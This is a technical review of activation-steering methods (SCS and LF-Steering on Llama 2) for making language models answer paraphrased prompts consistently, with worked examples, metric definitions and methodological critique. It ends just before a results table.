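# Activation steering to reduce inconsistent behaviour in language models, and the components behind it

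## What inconsistent behaviour is and how activations are changed

A language model is inconsistent when it behaves differently on inputs that call for the same behaviour. *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) gives an example from the medical model MedGemma-4B. For one chest X-ray, the model answered yes to "Is there pleural effusion?" and no to "Is pleural fluid present?", though both questions ask whether fluid has collected around the lung.

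A language model is semantically consistent if it gives the same answer to prompts that mean the same thing. *Enhancing Semantic Consistency of Large Language Models through Model Editing* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) defines the term without reference to accuracy, so a model that gives the same wrong answer to every rewording of a question counts as perfectly consistent.

Further training can make a model more consistent by changing its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Activation steering instead changes the activations, the numbers the model computes while it processes a particular input, and leaves the weights unchanged. This requires some idea of where in the model to make the change, so work on steering usually includes an attempt to find the components (layers, attention heads or smaller units) involved in the inconsistency.

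### Four kinds of inconsistency

Researchers have studied changes of wording the most. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on reworded questions from four benchmarks of factual knowledge and mathematics. Average accuracy usually moved by five percentage points or less, but up to 23% of questions got a different grade on the original wording than by majority vote over all wordings, and up to 47% of question sets contained conflicting results. For example, the small model Qwen-3 1.7B had an accuracy of 16.9% on the TruthfulQA benchmark both on the original wordings and by majority vote, because gains on some questions cancelled losses on others. The grade (right, wrong or not attempted) still differed on 23% of the questions.

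Rewordings that changed the meaning probably account for only a small part of this pattern. Faghih and colleagues discarded near-copies, then kept a paraphrase only if both a language-model judge and a separate entailment model accepted it. Human annotators agreed with this filter on 92% to 98% of about 1,250 pairs, and the pattern remained under a stricter filter on one of the benchmarks.

Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, found that models gave more than one answer to 15% to 30% of multiple-choice questions across six wordings. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that replacing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)" affected models' moral verdicts. Newer models may be steadier. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026)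 reports that five model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, gave matching verdicts on nine or ten out of ten reworded moral scenarios. But ten pairs is such a small sample that these counts are also reasonably consistent with a true flip rate of 20%.

A model can also change its answer when the same material is in a different order, for instance when two answer options or two documents swap places. It may also follow a cue in the prompt that is irrelevant to the answer, such as a user's mention of the answer they favour. Over a long conversation, the model may abandon an earlier answer or lose the helpful assistant character it started with. These kinds of inconsistency can occur together. *Modeling and Predicting Multi-Turn Answer Instability in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a test with five follow-up turns, each of which pairs a challenge such as "Are you sure?"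 with a new wording of the question.

Deciding what counts as "the same" takes more judgement in some of these cases than in others. A paraphrase adds no new information, but a user's opinion is sometimes evidence, and a long conversation may give the model good reason to change its tone.

Random sampling can make a model answer the same prompt differently on two runs. Experimenters can remove this separate source of variation by always choosing the most probable next token.

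### The parts of a transformer

The models discussed here are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turn each token into a vector, a list of numbers. That vector then passes through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) introduced a description of this process that most steering work now uses. In it, each token position has a residual stream, a running vector to which every layer adds its output.

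Two sorts of component do the adding. An attention head reads from the streams of other tokens and writes what it has gathered into the stream of the current one. A layer has many heads, which work in parallel and independently. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a small network that works on one position at a time and moves nothing between tokens. If xᵢ is the stream as it enters layer i, u₁ to uₙ are the outputs of that layer's heads, and mᵢ is the output of its MLP, then

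aᵢ = xᵢ + u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ

xᵢ₊₁ = aᵢ + mᵢ

This leaves out layer normalisation, a rescaling step that does not affect the argument. After the last layer, the model converts the stream at the final position into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the more likely that token is to come next.

Steering is possible because the outputs of the heads are summed into the stream. Adding a vector to one head's output adds the same vector to the stream, where every later layer can read it. Elhage and colleagues also point out that rotating the whole stream, along with all the matrices that read from it and write to it, would not change what the model does. A single number in the stream therefore need not mean anything by itself, so researchers mostly look for directions, which are weighted combinations of many numbers.

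### Finding where to intervene

A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts whether a property is present by checking whether a weighted sum of a component's activations passes a threshold. To test for consistency, researchers can give the probe a head's outputs for two paraphrases and train it to predict whether the model will answer both the same way. If the probe predicts well on pairs it has not seen, the head's outputs contain information about consistency, but this does not show that the model uses that information.

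Activation patching directly tests whether a model uses particular activations. The experimenter runs the model on one prompt, stores some activations, and substitutes them for the corresponding ones during a run on another prompt. If the output changes, the replaced activations had an effect on it. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, used the method on Llama-3.1-8B, whose accuracy at naming antonyms could differ fourfold between prompts for the same words. In a simpler task, they stored the average output of certain heads on prompts like "The capital city of Japan is" and patched it into the bare prompt "Japan:", which doesn't indicate the task. Averaging over many countries preserves the idea of a capital city but not the specific answer, Tokyo. As a control, they patched in activations from a related task, naming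 a country's currency, and these did not have the same effect.

Heads and layers are coarse units, since each tends to mix several unrelated features. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to separate them. It is a second network, and it rewrites an activation h as a much longer list of features f, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds the activation from that list:

f = ReLU(W_enc h + b)

ĥ = W_dec f

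ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and training makes ĥ as close to h as possible while keeping few features active. Each feature has its own direction in activation space, given by one column of W_dec. In *LF-Steering*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a variant for Llama 2 that turns 4,096 numbers into 65,536 features and keeps only the 192 largest active. An experimenter can add to a single feature or clamp it, which means holding it at a fixed value (often zero) on every input.

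### The steering rule

Most steering methods are versions of one line:

h′ = h + αv

Here h is an activation, v is the steering vector, and α sets the strength. Steering adds the scaled vector to the activation at a chosen component each time the model runs.

Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) introduced activation addition, the simplest way to compute v, in *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*. They ran a model on "Love" and on "Hate", recorded the residual stream at one layer each time, and subtracted the second recording from the first. When they added a multiple of this difference to the stream, the model continued the prompt "I hate you because" with "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever." Earlier researchers had found steering vectors by an optimisation search, which activation addition doesn't need. Adding a vector for weddings at the best layer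 raised the share of GPT-2-XL's completions that mentioned wedding-related words from about 2% to over 90%.

The difference between the activations on two prompts also reflects anything else that distinguishes the prompts. Later methods reduce this effect by averaging over many prompts on each side. Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring*, explain why averaging alone is not enough. Activations share a large common offset rather than scattering around zero. The paper models each activation in a target set as the sum of a part due to the wanted behaviour, the offset, and noise. Averaging shrinks the noise but leaves the offset, which is unrelated to the behaviour, so they subtract the average activation on ordinary training text. On six simple tasks with the model GPT-J-6B, steering at layer 15 gave 45.7% accuracy with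 the subtraction and 29.2% without it.

To get a vector for consistency, Yang and colleagues, in their model-editing paper, take the average activation over prompts from consistently answered pairs and subtract the average over all prompts. This vector has the same direction as if they had subtracted the average over the inconsistent prompts, but it is (1 − p) times as long, where p is the share of prompts that are consistent.

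Two dimensions are enough to follow the arithmetic. Suppose two consistent prompts have activations (4, 0) and (4, 2), with average (4, 1), and two inconsistent ones have (1, 1) and (3, 3), with average (2, 2). Then

v = (4, 1) − (2, 2) = (2, −1)

Suppose also that the rest of the model simply subtracts the second number from the first to get the margin, the logit for yes minus the logit for no. A positive margin means yes. Now take a new question in two wordings and steer both with α = 1:

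| | Activation | Margin | Answer | Steered activation | Steered margin | Steered answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording A | (1, 2) | −1 | no | (3, 1) | 2 | yes |
| Wording B | (2, 1) | 1 | yes | (4, 0) | 4 | yes |

The contradiction is gone, but the two margins are still 2 apart because the same vector was added to both. Each rose by 3, which put them on the same side of zero. Any other question's margins also rise by 3, so a question with margins of −2 and −1.5, a consistent no, becomes a consistent yes. In a real model, the layers after the addition are not linear and may bring the two wordings closer together or drive them apart, but the addition itself does not pull paraphrases towards each other. Clamping, by contrast, holds a feature at one value, so if the feature is high for one wording and low for the other, clamping removes that part of the difference.

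The strength α also matters. With α = 5, the activation for wording A would move to (11, −3), far from any activation in the example, and a real model has not been trained to continue from such an activation.

### Measuring consistency

For yes/no questions, the most common measure is the flip rate, the share of cases in which rewording the question changes the answer. The table has ten invented questions, each worded in two ways.

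| Question | Correct answer | Wording A | Wording B | Flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | yes | |
| 2 | yes | yes | yes | |
| 3 | yes | yes | yes | |
| 4 | yes | yes | no | × |
| 5 | yes | no | yes | × |
| 6 | yes | no | no | |
| 7 | no | no | no | |
| 8 | no | no | no | |
| 9 | no | no | yes | × |
| 10 | no | yes | no | × |

Four of the ten answers change, so the flip rate is 40%. Accuracy is 7 out of 10 in both wordings, so a test that measured only accuracy would show no difference between them. The model answers five questions correctly in both wordings and nine in at least one. Faghih and colleagues call the difference between those two figures, here 50% and 90%, the reliability gap.

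With more than two wordings, the flip rate can be counted per question or per pair. The rate per question is the share of questions on which at least one rewording changes the answer, while the rate per pair is the share of pairs of wordings that disagree. If a third wording always gets the same answer as wording A, the rate per question stays at 40%. Each question now has three pairs, and two of them disagree on each of the four unstable questions, so the rate per pair is 8 out of 30, or 27%. Adding wordings can raise the rate per question but never lower it, so a flip rate is hard to compare with others unless its unit is stated. *PSF-Med* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) defines its flip rate per question but labels the rates in its main results as per paraphrase. It also reports a rate over all pairs for a subset of 500 questions. That rate correlated strongly with the paper's usual measure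 (r = 0.94) and ranked the models in the same order, so the choice of unit may affect the ranking of models less than the size of the rate.

A flip rate does not measure how close a model came to flipping. The margin difference, |m − m′|, where m and m′ are the margins for the two wordings, captures this. Margins of 6 and 0.5 both mean yes, but the difference of 5.5 suggests that a third wording could easily produce a no. In the example above, steering removed the flip but left the margin difference at 2.

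Some studies reword the instruction for a whole task ("Respond with 'positive' or 'negative'") and report the standard deviation of accuracy across instructions. Accuracies of 60%, 70% and 80% have a standard deviation of about 8 points. This measure is easy to compute but can miss changes in individual answers. For the ten questions above, it is zero despite the four flips. In *Flip-Flop Consistency*, Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues (2025) relay a related complaint that variation in accuracy cannot distinguish a model that always gives the same wrong answer from one that gives a different wrong answer each time.

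Free-text answers need a different measure, because two answers can agree without matching word for word. The usual choice is mean pairwise similarity. Another model turns each answer into a vector, and the score is the average, over all pairs of vectors, of the cosine of the angle between them (1 when they point the same way). The score measures how similar the texts are, which is not quite the same as agreement, so two sentences that differ only in the city they name may score high.

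A useless model can get a perfect score on each of these measures. If the model in the table answered yes to everything, its flip rate would be zero, its margin difference could also be zero, and its accuracy would be 60% in both wordings, because six of the ten correct answers are yes. This is constant-answer collapse. When Sadanandan and Behzadan trained MedGemma-4B for consistency alone, it ended up answering yes to every question.

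Reports of consistency therefore also need to include accuracy, preferably broken down by correct answer. In the invented example, overall accuracy fell only from 70% to 60%, and the share of questions answered correctly in both wordings rose from 50% to 60%, but accuracy on the four questions whose answer is "no" fell from 75% to zero.

When a question has no correct answer, as in many moral dilemmas, one can test a model's consistency by reversing the question. A model that always answers "no" gives the same answer to every paraphrase of "Should the city lift the ban?" but contradicts itself when asked whether the city should keep the ban. PsyPost, a psychology news site, reported on an experiment in which language models leaned towards "no", so that rephrasing a dilemma could reverse their recommendation. The human participants did not show the same pattern.

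## Shifting attention heads in Llama 2 to steady answers to paraphrases

The 2024 model-editing paper by Yang and colleagues was, as far as they knew, the first attempt to reduce inconsistency across paraphrases by changing a model's internal components. They used only the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023. They named the method Semantic Consistency Steering (SCS) in a follow-up paper, *LF-Steering*, which used the same model and copied the earlier results instead of running SCS again. Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment on a newer model.

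SCS looks for components whose outputs predict whether the model will give two paraphrases the same answer. It then moves those outputs towards their average on prompts that the model answers consistently.

### Collecting pairs that agree and disagree

Yang and colleagues started from three existing datasets. The task in SST2 is to judge whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative, in MRPC to judge whether two sentences mean the same, and in BOOLQ to answer yes/no questions. They wrote one instruction for each task and had GPT-4 rephrase it in 30 ways to create RobustSST2, RobustMRPC and RobustBOOLQ. Only the instruction varies in these datasets, while the text it applies to stays the same.

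The researchers used 24 of the 30 instructions to build the method and kept six for testing, along with separate test items. Twenty-four instructions make 24 × 23 / 2 = 276 pairs of prompts for each item. Llama 2 answered both prompts in each pair, and the researchers labelled the pair c = 1 if the answers agreed and c = 0 if they didn't. For each task, they drew 250 pairs with each label, 500 in total.

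Two further datasets, on sports and capital cities, come from PopQA, a collection of factual questions, and require free-text answers. In these, the wording of the question itself changes, as in "What is Ireland's capital?" and "The capital city of Ireland is what?" GPT-4 can judge whether two free-text answers agree.

### Locating the components

Llama 2 7B has 32 layers with 32 attention heads each, so there are 1,024 heads and 32 MLPs to examine. For every one of them, Yang and colleagues trained a linear probe on the component's outputs for the two prompts p and q, joined end to end:

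f(p, q) = [h(p) ; h(q)]

Here h(p) is the output at the last token of p. Each token in such a model can read only the tokens before it, so the last position is the only one with access to the whole prompt. The probe predicts agreement when

w₁ · h(p) + w₂ · h(q) + w₀ > 0

where training sets the weights w₁, w₂ and w₀. The researchers trained each probe on 400 pairs, measured its accuracy on the other 100, and kept the K components with the most accurate probes.

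The accurate probes were mostly in layers 11 to 32. Probes in the earliest layers were around 50% accurate, no better than guessing. When Yang and colleagues later probed whole layers for *LF-Steering*, accuracy reached about 65% in the early layers and was highest from layer 17 onwards. The two findings are compatible because a layer's hidden state accumulates the outputs of all the components before it, so it contains more information than any one of them.

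A hundred pairs is a small sample for ranking 1,056 components. A probe that had learned nothing would score 50% on average, with a standard deviation of five points, and the best of 1,056 such probes would score about 66%. Some useless components could therefore make the list, although chance would not produce a cluster in the later layers.

### Shifting them

SCS then applies the steering rule to each component it keeps, with a vector computed from the 400 training pairs:

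b = (mean of h over prompts with c = 1) − (mean of h over all prompts)

ĥ = h + αb

Yang and colleagues set α to 5. About half of the prompts come from consistent pairs, so b is about half the gap between the consistent and inconsistent averages. An α of 2 would therefore move the average inconsistent output roughly to the consistent average, while an α of 5 moves it past that average by about one and a half times the gap. Outputs that were already typical of consistent prompts move by the same amount.

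Because b is the same for every input, adding it gives the component a new bias term (a constant added to its output). The paper therefore describes the method as model editing.

### Results

For the three classification tasks, the researchers reported accuracy and its standard deviation across instructions. For PopQA, they reported accuracy and the mean pairwise similarity of the answers, which is higher when the answers are more consistent.

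| Dataset | Test cases | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Consistency measure before | Consistency measure after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RobustBOOLQ | 1,000 | 46.40% | 57.50% | SD 10.55 | SD 5.10 |
| RobustSST2 | 872 | 85.66% | 89.90% | SD 4.88 | SD 4.54 |
| RobustMRPC | 408 | 67.15% | 68.62% | SD 5.36 | SD 4.47 |
| PopQA sport | 3,829 | 50.83% | 53.20% | similarity 0.79 | similarity 0.80 |
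| PopQA capital | 4,515 | 73.33% | 74.36% | similarity 0.73 | similarity 0.77 |

All ten figures improved, but by very different amounts. The steered model answered 111 more questions correctly out of 1,000 on RobustBOOLQ, but only six more out of 408 on RobustMRPC, a gain that could easily be due to chance. Fine-tuning on the same number of examples gave higher accuracy on four of the five datasets, though it took more computing time.

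None of these measures is a flip rate, and the paper doesn't report how many questions received the same answer under all six instructions. That count would help because RobustBOOLQ accuracy after steering is still not far above chance.

### How the choice of test prompts affects the figures

To build the test set, Yang and colleagues first ran the unsteered model on each item with all six held-out instructions. If it gave the same answer every time, they picked one of the six prompts at random. If it gave several different answers, they picked one prompt for each answer. They wanted to include hard cases while keeping some that the model already got right.

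This rule lowers the unsteered model's score on questions it usually gets right. Suppose the model answers a yes/no question correctly under five instructions and wrongly under one. Its accuracy over the six prompts is 83%, but the test set contains one prompt it answered correctly and one it answered wrongly, so it scores 50%. Now suppose a change to the model only reshuffles its answers, so that it has a five-in-six chance of answering each prompt correctly. Its expected score on the two selected prompts rises from 50% to 83%, even though it is no more accurate or consistent than before. On a question the model usually gets wrong, the same reshuffling would lower the score. This effect, called regression to the mean, could account for part of the improvement in the table.

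The rule also makes the standard deviations harder to interpret. Each test case is a single prompt with a single instruction, so if the researchers computed the spread from the test set, as their description suggests, they compared the six instructions on partly different questions. If the 408 RobustMRPC cases divide evenly, each instruction has 68. An accuracy of 67% measured on 68 questions has a standard error of about 5.7 points, so six equally good instructions would typically show a spread of about that size by chance. The reported values, 5.36 before steering and 4.47 after, are therefore no evidence that the instructions differed before steering or that steering made them more alike.

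By the same calculation, chance alone would produce a spread of about 2.9 points on RobustSST2 and 3.9 on RobustBOOLQ. The drop is large compared with this noise only on RobustBOOLQ, where the spread fell from 10.55 to 5.10, and that result is based on just six instructions.

### Controls and settings

Two control experiments on RobustMRPC test whether the choice of components and the direction of the shift matter:

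| Condition | Accuracy | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 67.15% | 5.36 |
| SCS | 68.62% | 4.47 |
| Same number of random components | 61.51% | 10.86 |
| Random direction | 64.46% | 6.20 |

Both controls did worse than the unmodified model, by 23 and 11 answers. Since a random shift did not raise accuracy, regression to the mean is somewhat less of a concern. The result also makes it unlikely that just any disturbance of the right size would have the same effect as SCS.

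But the comparison with random components is less informative than it looks, because about a third of them lie in the first ten layers. SCS rarely intervenes there, and a change made that early passes through many more layers before it reaches the output. Choosing random heads from layers 11 to 32 would be a fairer test of the probes. Yang and colleagues drew the random directions from a normal distribution and do not mention matching their length to that of the real vectors, so the damage may partly come from using longer vectors. They ran both controls only on the dataset with the smallest gain in correct answers, and not on RobustBOOLQ, where a control would have been most useful.

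In *LF-Steering*, Yang and colleagues also compared SCS, which shifts individual heads, with contrastive activation addition (CAA), which adds an average difference vector to a whole layer. On RobustMRPC, CAA reached 68.38% accuracy, one fewer correct answer than SCS, and it was slightly ahead of SCS on both PopQA sets. SCS did better on RobustSST2 (89.90% against 86.46%) and RobustBOOLQ (57.50% against 53.90%). So on three of the five datasets, searching through a thousand heads gained little or nothing over shifting one layer, although the researchers had picked that layer with the same kind of probe.

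The number of components, K, matters a good deal. Yang and colleagues tried values from 5 to 55 on RobustSST2. Accuracy was highest at 25 and declined from 35 upwards, and they warn that too much editing can make the model collapse. They also varied the strength α on the same dataset:

| α | Accuracy | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (unsteered) | 85.66% | 4.88 |
| 1 | 89.90% | 4.54 |
| 3 | 89.90% | 2.98 |
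| 5 | 89.90% | 4.54 |
| 7 | 88.53% | 5.09 |
| 9 | 83.48% | 7.50 |

They say the method improves both measures for all values from 1 to 7, but at 7 the standard deviation is slightly higher than the unsteered model's. The rows for 1 and 5 are identical to two decimal places, which may be a coincidence or a copying error in one of them. At 9 the model does worse on both measures than it does without steering.

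To check for side effects, the researchers tested the model they had steered for RobustMRPC on 500 items from each of four unrelated datasets. Accuracy rose from 70.00% to 70.20% at sorting news articles by topic (AG News) and from 88.60% to 89.40% at judging film reviews (IMDB), or one and four more correct answers respectively. On the two summarisation datasets, ROUGE-L, a score for word overlap with a reference summary, fell from 21.36 to 21.14 for CNN/Daily Mail and rose from 14.28 to 14.45 for XSum.

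Yang and colleagues measured only task performance on the four datasets, not consistency. They present the results as evidence that the method generalises, but the results show only that the shift did little harm to performance on them. That is useful to know, though the vector was perhaps unlikely to do much elsewhere, since it changed the total on its own task by only six answers. They did not run the same test with the RobustBOOLQ vector, whose effect was much larger.

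### What a successful probe shows

Yang and colleagues explicitly assume that if the outputs of certain components predict when the model will be inconsistent, "these components are actually the causes" of the inconsistency. The step from locating components to steering them rests on this assumption. A probe cannot establish it, because a head's output can predict inconsistency without causing it.

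Many of the accurate probes were in the late layers. The model's answer may be largely fixed by that point, and the heads' outputs are likely to reflect it. Since the researchers derived the label c from the answers, a component that only passes the answer along will help predict the label.

The probe is linear, which adds to the problem. If a head outputs a single number, 1 when the answer will be yes and −1 when it will be no, the consistent pairs are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the inconsistent ones are (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Agreement depends on whether the two numbers match, and no weighted sum can test for that. A linear probe can get at most three of the four combinations right, for instance by predicting agreement only when both numbers are 1. This rule can still score highly. If 90% of the consistent pairs are yes-yes, it is correct on 95% of a set with equal numbers of consistent and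 inconsistent pairs.

SCS would then select this head and push it towards yes. The head's average output is 0.8 over the consistent prompts and 0 over the inconsistent ones, which gives 0.4 over all prompts. The vector is b = 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4, and with α = 5 the shift is 2, which turns every −1 into a 1. If the model's answer depended only on this head, the model would answer yes to every prompt, which is constant-answer collapse.

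Real heads in Llama 2 output 128 numbers rather than one. Giving the same answer every time can't explain the RobustSST2 result, because positive and negative sentences are about equally common in that dataset and a constant answer wouldn't reach 90%. On RobustBOOLQ, though, a partial drift towards one answer could explain some of the gain, and the paper doesn't break accuracy down by correct answer.

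A probe might also respond to the wording of the instruction. Kang, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *When Format Changes Meaning*, gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the same multiple-choice questions in eight formats that differed only in spacing and capital letters. A linear probe on the last layer identified a prompt's format with over 99% accuracy. If Llama 2's heads encode an instruction's wording similarly, a probe could learn which of the 24 instructions tend to produce unusual answers and predict disagreement whenever one appears. Testing on the 100 held-out pairs would not reveal this, because they use the same 24 instructions.

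A third possibility is that the heads reflect the model's confidence. Kang and colleagues also found that the probability the model gave to its answer correlated with the answer's consistency across formats, with coefficients between 0.30 and 0.67 in 13 cases. When the model is nearly undecided on a question, its answer flips easily, so a head whose output reflects the model's certainty would score well in the SCS search. Raising that head's output might make answers firmer, whether right or wrong.

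### Consistent prompts and correct ones

The steering vector has the same problem, since it points towards prompts that Llama 2 answered consistently, including questions it got wrong under both instructions. The vector is built without using the correct answers, so it is a little surprising that accuracy rose on all five datasets.

One plausible explanation comes from earlier findings, cited by Hejabi and colleagues, that an answer that stays the same across wordings is more likely to be right, whereas wrong answers tend to vary. If so, the average over consistent prompts is mostly an average over correct ones, and b would partly be a direction towards correctness. But on tasks where a model repeats the same wrong answer across wordings, the consistent prompts are the ones it gets wrong, and SCS would push it towards wrong answers.

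A method can avoid the ambiguity by using the correct answers. *COMPASS* (2026) describes a procedure for reasoning problems that also shifts selected attention heads, but computes each head's direction as its average output on correctly answered problems minus its average output on incorrectly answered ones. It selects heads by an attribution score and expresses the strength of the shift in standard deviations of each head's own activations, so that a given setting is comparable across heads. The procedure requires the correct answers to the training problems, while SCS needs only pairs of paraphrases and the model's own replies.

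### Testing for causes

Activation patching between two instructions that lead to different answers would test the selected heads more directly. Yang and colleagues did not do this, and they leave the causal mechanisms for future work.

*Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026) reports a related experiment with entire hidden states. It covers 11 models, including versions of GPT-2, Qwen1.5 and Llama 3.2, and uses pairs of prompts with the same meaning. At a chosen layer, the experiment replaced the hidden state for one wording with the hidden state for the other, and the rest of the model ran as usual. It measured the gap between the two wordings in the log-probability of the correct answer. For Qwen1.5-4B on a set of science questions, the gap was 2.49 without intervention. It fell to 1.66 with the swap a quarter of the way through the layers, to 1.06 halfway, and to 0.73 at three quarters.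 The gap narrowed for every model, dataset and depth.

This is evidence that differences in the hidden state cause differences in the output, and SCS has no such evidence for its heads. Some of the effect is almost inevitable, because a swap near the end leaves few layers in which the two runs could diverge again. The experiment also provides no evidence about individual heads. The components most affected by a change of wording may not be the ones to repair. In *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate*, Labiosa, Buff and colleagues (2026) studied typing errors in two models and found that restoring the original activations tended to help least in the layers where activations had changed most.

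### Related methods on newer models

SCS takes its general plan from inference-time intervention (ITI), a 2023 method that Kenneth Li and colleagues designed to make answers more truthful. Both methods rank attention heads with linear probes and shift the best ones along the difference between two average activations, but ITI's averages come from true and false answers. ITI has performed poorly on newer models, and those results are the closest available guide to how well SCS might carry over to them.

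Zhan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *REAL*, ran ITI on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. ITI raised accuracy from 28.52% to 32.80% on the Llama 2 model that SCS used, but lowered it from 38.56% to 36.71% on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and from 40.21% to 24.48% on Qwen2.5 7B Instruct. The researchers suspect that the drops come from grouped-query attention, a design in newer models in which several heads share some of their computations.

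The choice of heads seems to cause much of the trouble. Zhan and colleagues kept the average-difference vectors but used a small nonlinear network for each head to select which heads to shift, and scaled each shift by the head's score. With these changes, accuracy rose above the unsteered level, to 42.11% on the Llama model and 44.43% on the Qwen model. For Qwen, their method's top 48 heads overlapped little with the 48 from the linear probes. They were promoting their own method and may have tuned ITI less carefully, but a 16-point drop is hard to explain by tuning alone.

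Linear methods have worked on some newer models. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) reports that shifting attention heads along probe-derived directions made Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2 less likely to give in to a user's challenge, and that this worked better than shifting MLP outputs or the residual stream.

The study closest in aim to SCS is *Fragile Reasoning* by Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026). They made harmless changes to 677 school mathematics problems, such as swapping characters' names or writing "5 dollars" for "$5", and counted a flip when a model solved the original but not the altered version. The flip rate per problem was 45.1% for Mistral-7B, 33.5% for Llama-3-8B and 28.8% for Qwen2.5-7B. To repair the flips, they took the average difference between the hidden states for original and altered problems and added it at selected layers. This fixed 27 of 222 flips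 in Llama-3 (12.2%), 14 of 195 in Qwen2.5 (7.2%) and 16 of 305 in Mistral (5.2%).

The components behind the flips also seemed to differ between the models. Han and colleagues switched off one component type at a time. In Mistral, removing a layer's attention output restored the right answer more often than removing its MLP output (27 against 21 of 60 flips), while in Qwen2.5 removing the MLP output restored it more often (29 against 24). Most of the components that Yang and colleagues selected in Llama 2 were attention heads, but that may not hold for other models.

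In Llama-3, patching recovered 43 of 60 flips (72%), compared with 12% for the steering vector. Han and colleagues patched the model by copying the hidden states from its run on the original problem into its run on the altered version. The two figures are not strictly comparable, since a patch copies information from a run that has already reached the right answer. Still, the gap suggests that the correction a model needs varies from problem to problem, and that a vector averaged over many problems, like the one in SCS, contains only the part they share.

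## Steering sparse-autoencoder features in Llama 2

In *LF-Steering*, the January 2025 follow-up to SCS, Yang and colleagues tried to steer more precisely. They used a sparse autoencoder to split one layer's activations into features, then raised selected features. They used the same five datasets and measures as SCS, so the results can be compared directly.

### Why heads are hard to steer precisely

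Polysemanticity is the mixing of unrelated features in one head or neuron. The usual explanation is that a model has more features to represent than it has dimensions, so it represents each one as a direction, and these directions overlap.

Suppose a head outputs two numbers. Later layers use the direction (1, 0) to measure whether the prompt needs a yes or no answer, and (0.6, 0.8) to measure whether the text is about law. Adding 5 × (1, 0) raises the yes-or-no measurement by 5, but also raises the law measurement by 3. Adding a difference between two averages usually has worse side effects, because that difference already blends many such directions.

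Raising an SAE feature still adds its direction to the activation, so anything that later layers read along an overlapping direction changes too. With an SAE, though, an experimenter can leave out the parts of the blend that seem irrelevant, and can raise a feature only on prompts where it is already active.

### From one layer to a list of features

Yang and colleagues first trained the same kind of probe as in SCS on each layer's hidden states and chose the layer whose probe was most accurate.

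They then trained a TopK SAE on that layer, using a collection of 850,000 public texts from various domains so that the features would not be specific to the test tasks:

f(h) = TopK(W_enc(h − b))

ĥ = W_dec f(h) + b

TopK replaces ReLU and sets all but the 192 largest of the 65,536 feature values to zero. The training run was fairly small, with 32,000 steps on eight GPUs that each processed one text per step. That comes to 256,000 texts, less than a third of the collection, unless each step combined several batches. Yang and colleagues don't report how closely ĥ matched h.

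To find features related to inconsistency, they collected another 500 pairs of prompts, (u, v), in which the model answered u correctly and its paraphrase v wrongly. For each feature i, they averaged the size of the difference at the last token:

gᵢ = average of |fᵢ(u) − fᵢ(v)| over the 500 pairs

They selected the features for which gᵢ exceeds a threshold t = 0.1. When a new prompt comes in, the method raises each selected feature that is active:

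fᵢ′ = fᵢ + αgᵢ if i is selected and fᵢ ≠ 0

All other features keep their values. With α = 20, each selected feature rises by at least 2 whenever it is active. Different prompts activate different features, so the total shift varies with the input, whereas in SCS it is constant.

An SAE never rebuilds an activation perfectly, and researchers often add the lost part back after editing the features. Yang and colleagues don't say whether they did. If they didn't, replacing h with ĥ could have changed some answers even without steering. A run with α = 0 would have measured this, but the lowest value they tried was 5.

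### A rule that only pushes upwards

The selection formula printed in the paper, |gᵢ − t| > 0, would select practically all 65,536 features, because it excludes only those whose average difference is exactly 0.1. It is probably a misprint for gᵢ > t, the rule described in the text. Yang and colleagues varied t from 0.05 to 0.30 and found that accuracy peaked at about 0.10 and fell clearly from 0.25, so the threshold did affect the results.

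The absolute value in gᵢ has larger consequences. Consider three invented features:

| Feature | Value when the answer is right | Value when the answer is wrong | gᵢ | Average signed difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| B | 1 | 3 | 2 | −2 |
| C | 3 in half the pairs, 1 in the others | 1 in half the pairs, 3 in the others | 2 | 0 |

The method adds 40 to each of the three features when that feature is active. This is the wrong direction for B, which was lower when the model answered correctly. C varies with the wording but is unrelated to correctness on average. The method uses the correct answers to choose the pairs, but gᵢ does not depend on which wording got the right answer, since swapping u and v in any pair would leave it unchanged.

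The rule can also increase the difference between paraphrases. If a feature with gᵢ = 0.1 has the value 0.5 for one wording and 0 for the other, steering changes 0.5 to 2.5 and leaves 0 unchanged, so the difference grows fivefold. Features that are active for only one of the two wordings are also likely to have a large gᵢ.

The formula therefore gives little reason to expect consistency, and any improvement probably depends on what the selected features do. Yang and colleagues inspected a few of the top-ranked features by hand. On RobustBOOLQ, feature 15780 was active on phrases such as "Respond with 'yes' or 'no'", so they labelled it "looking for answer". On the capital-cities questions, feature 26247 was active on questions about places. Raising features like these might make the task more prominent to the model however the prompt is worded. They didn't test this by steering either feature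 alone.

### Results on the five datasets

Yang and colleagues compared LF-Steering with SCS, and with CAA and ActAdd, which both shift the whole chosen layer. ActAdd is Turner and colleagues' activation addition, here using a vector from one randomly chosen pair of prompts. Each cell gives accuracy in per cent, with the standard deviation across instructions in brackets or, for PopQA, the similarity of the answers.

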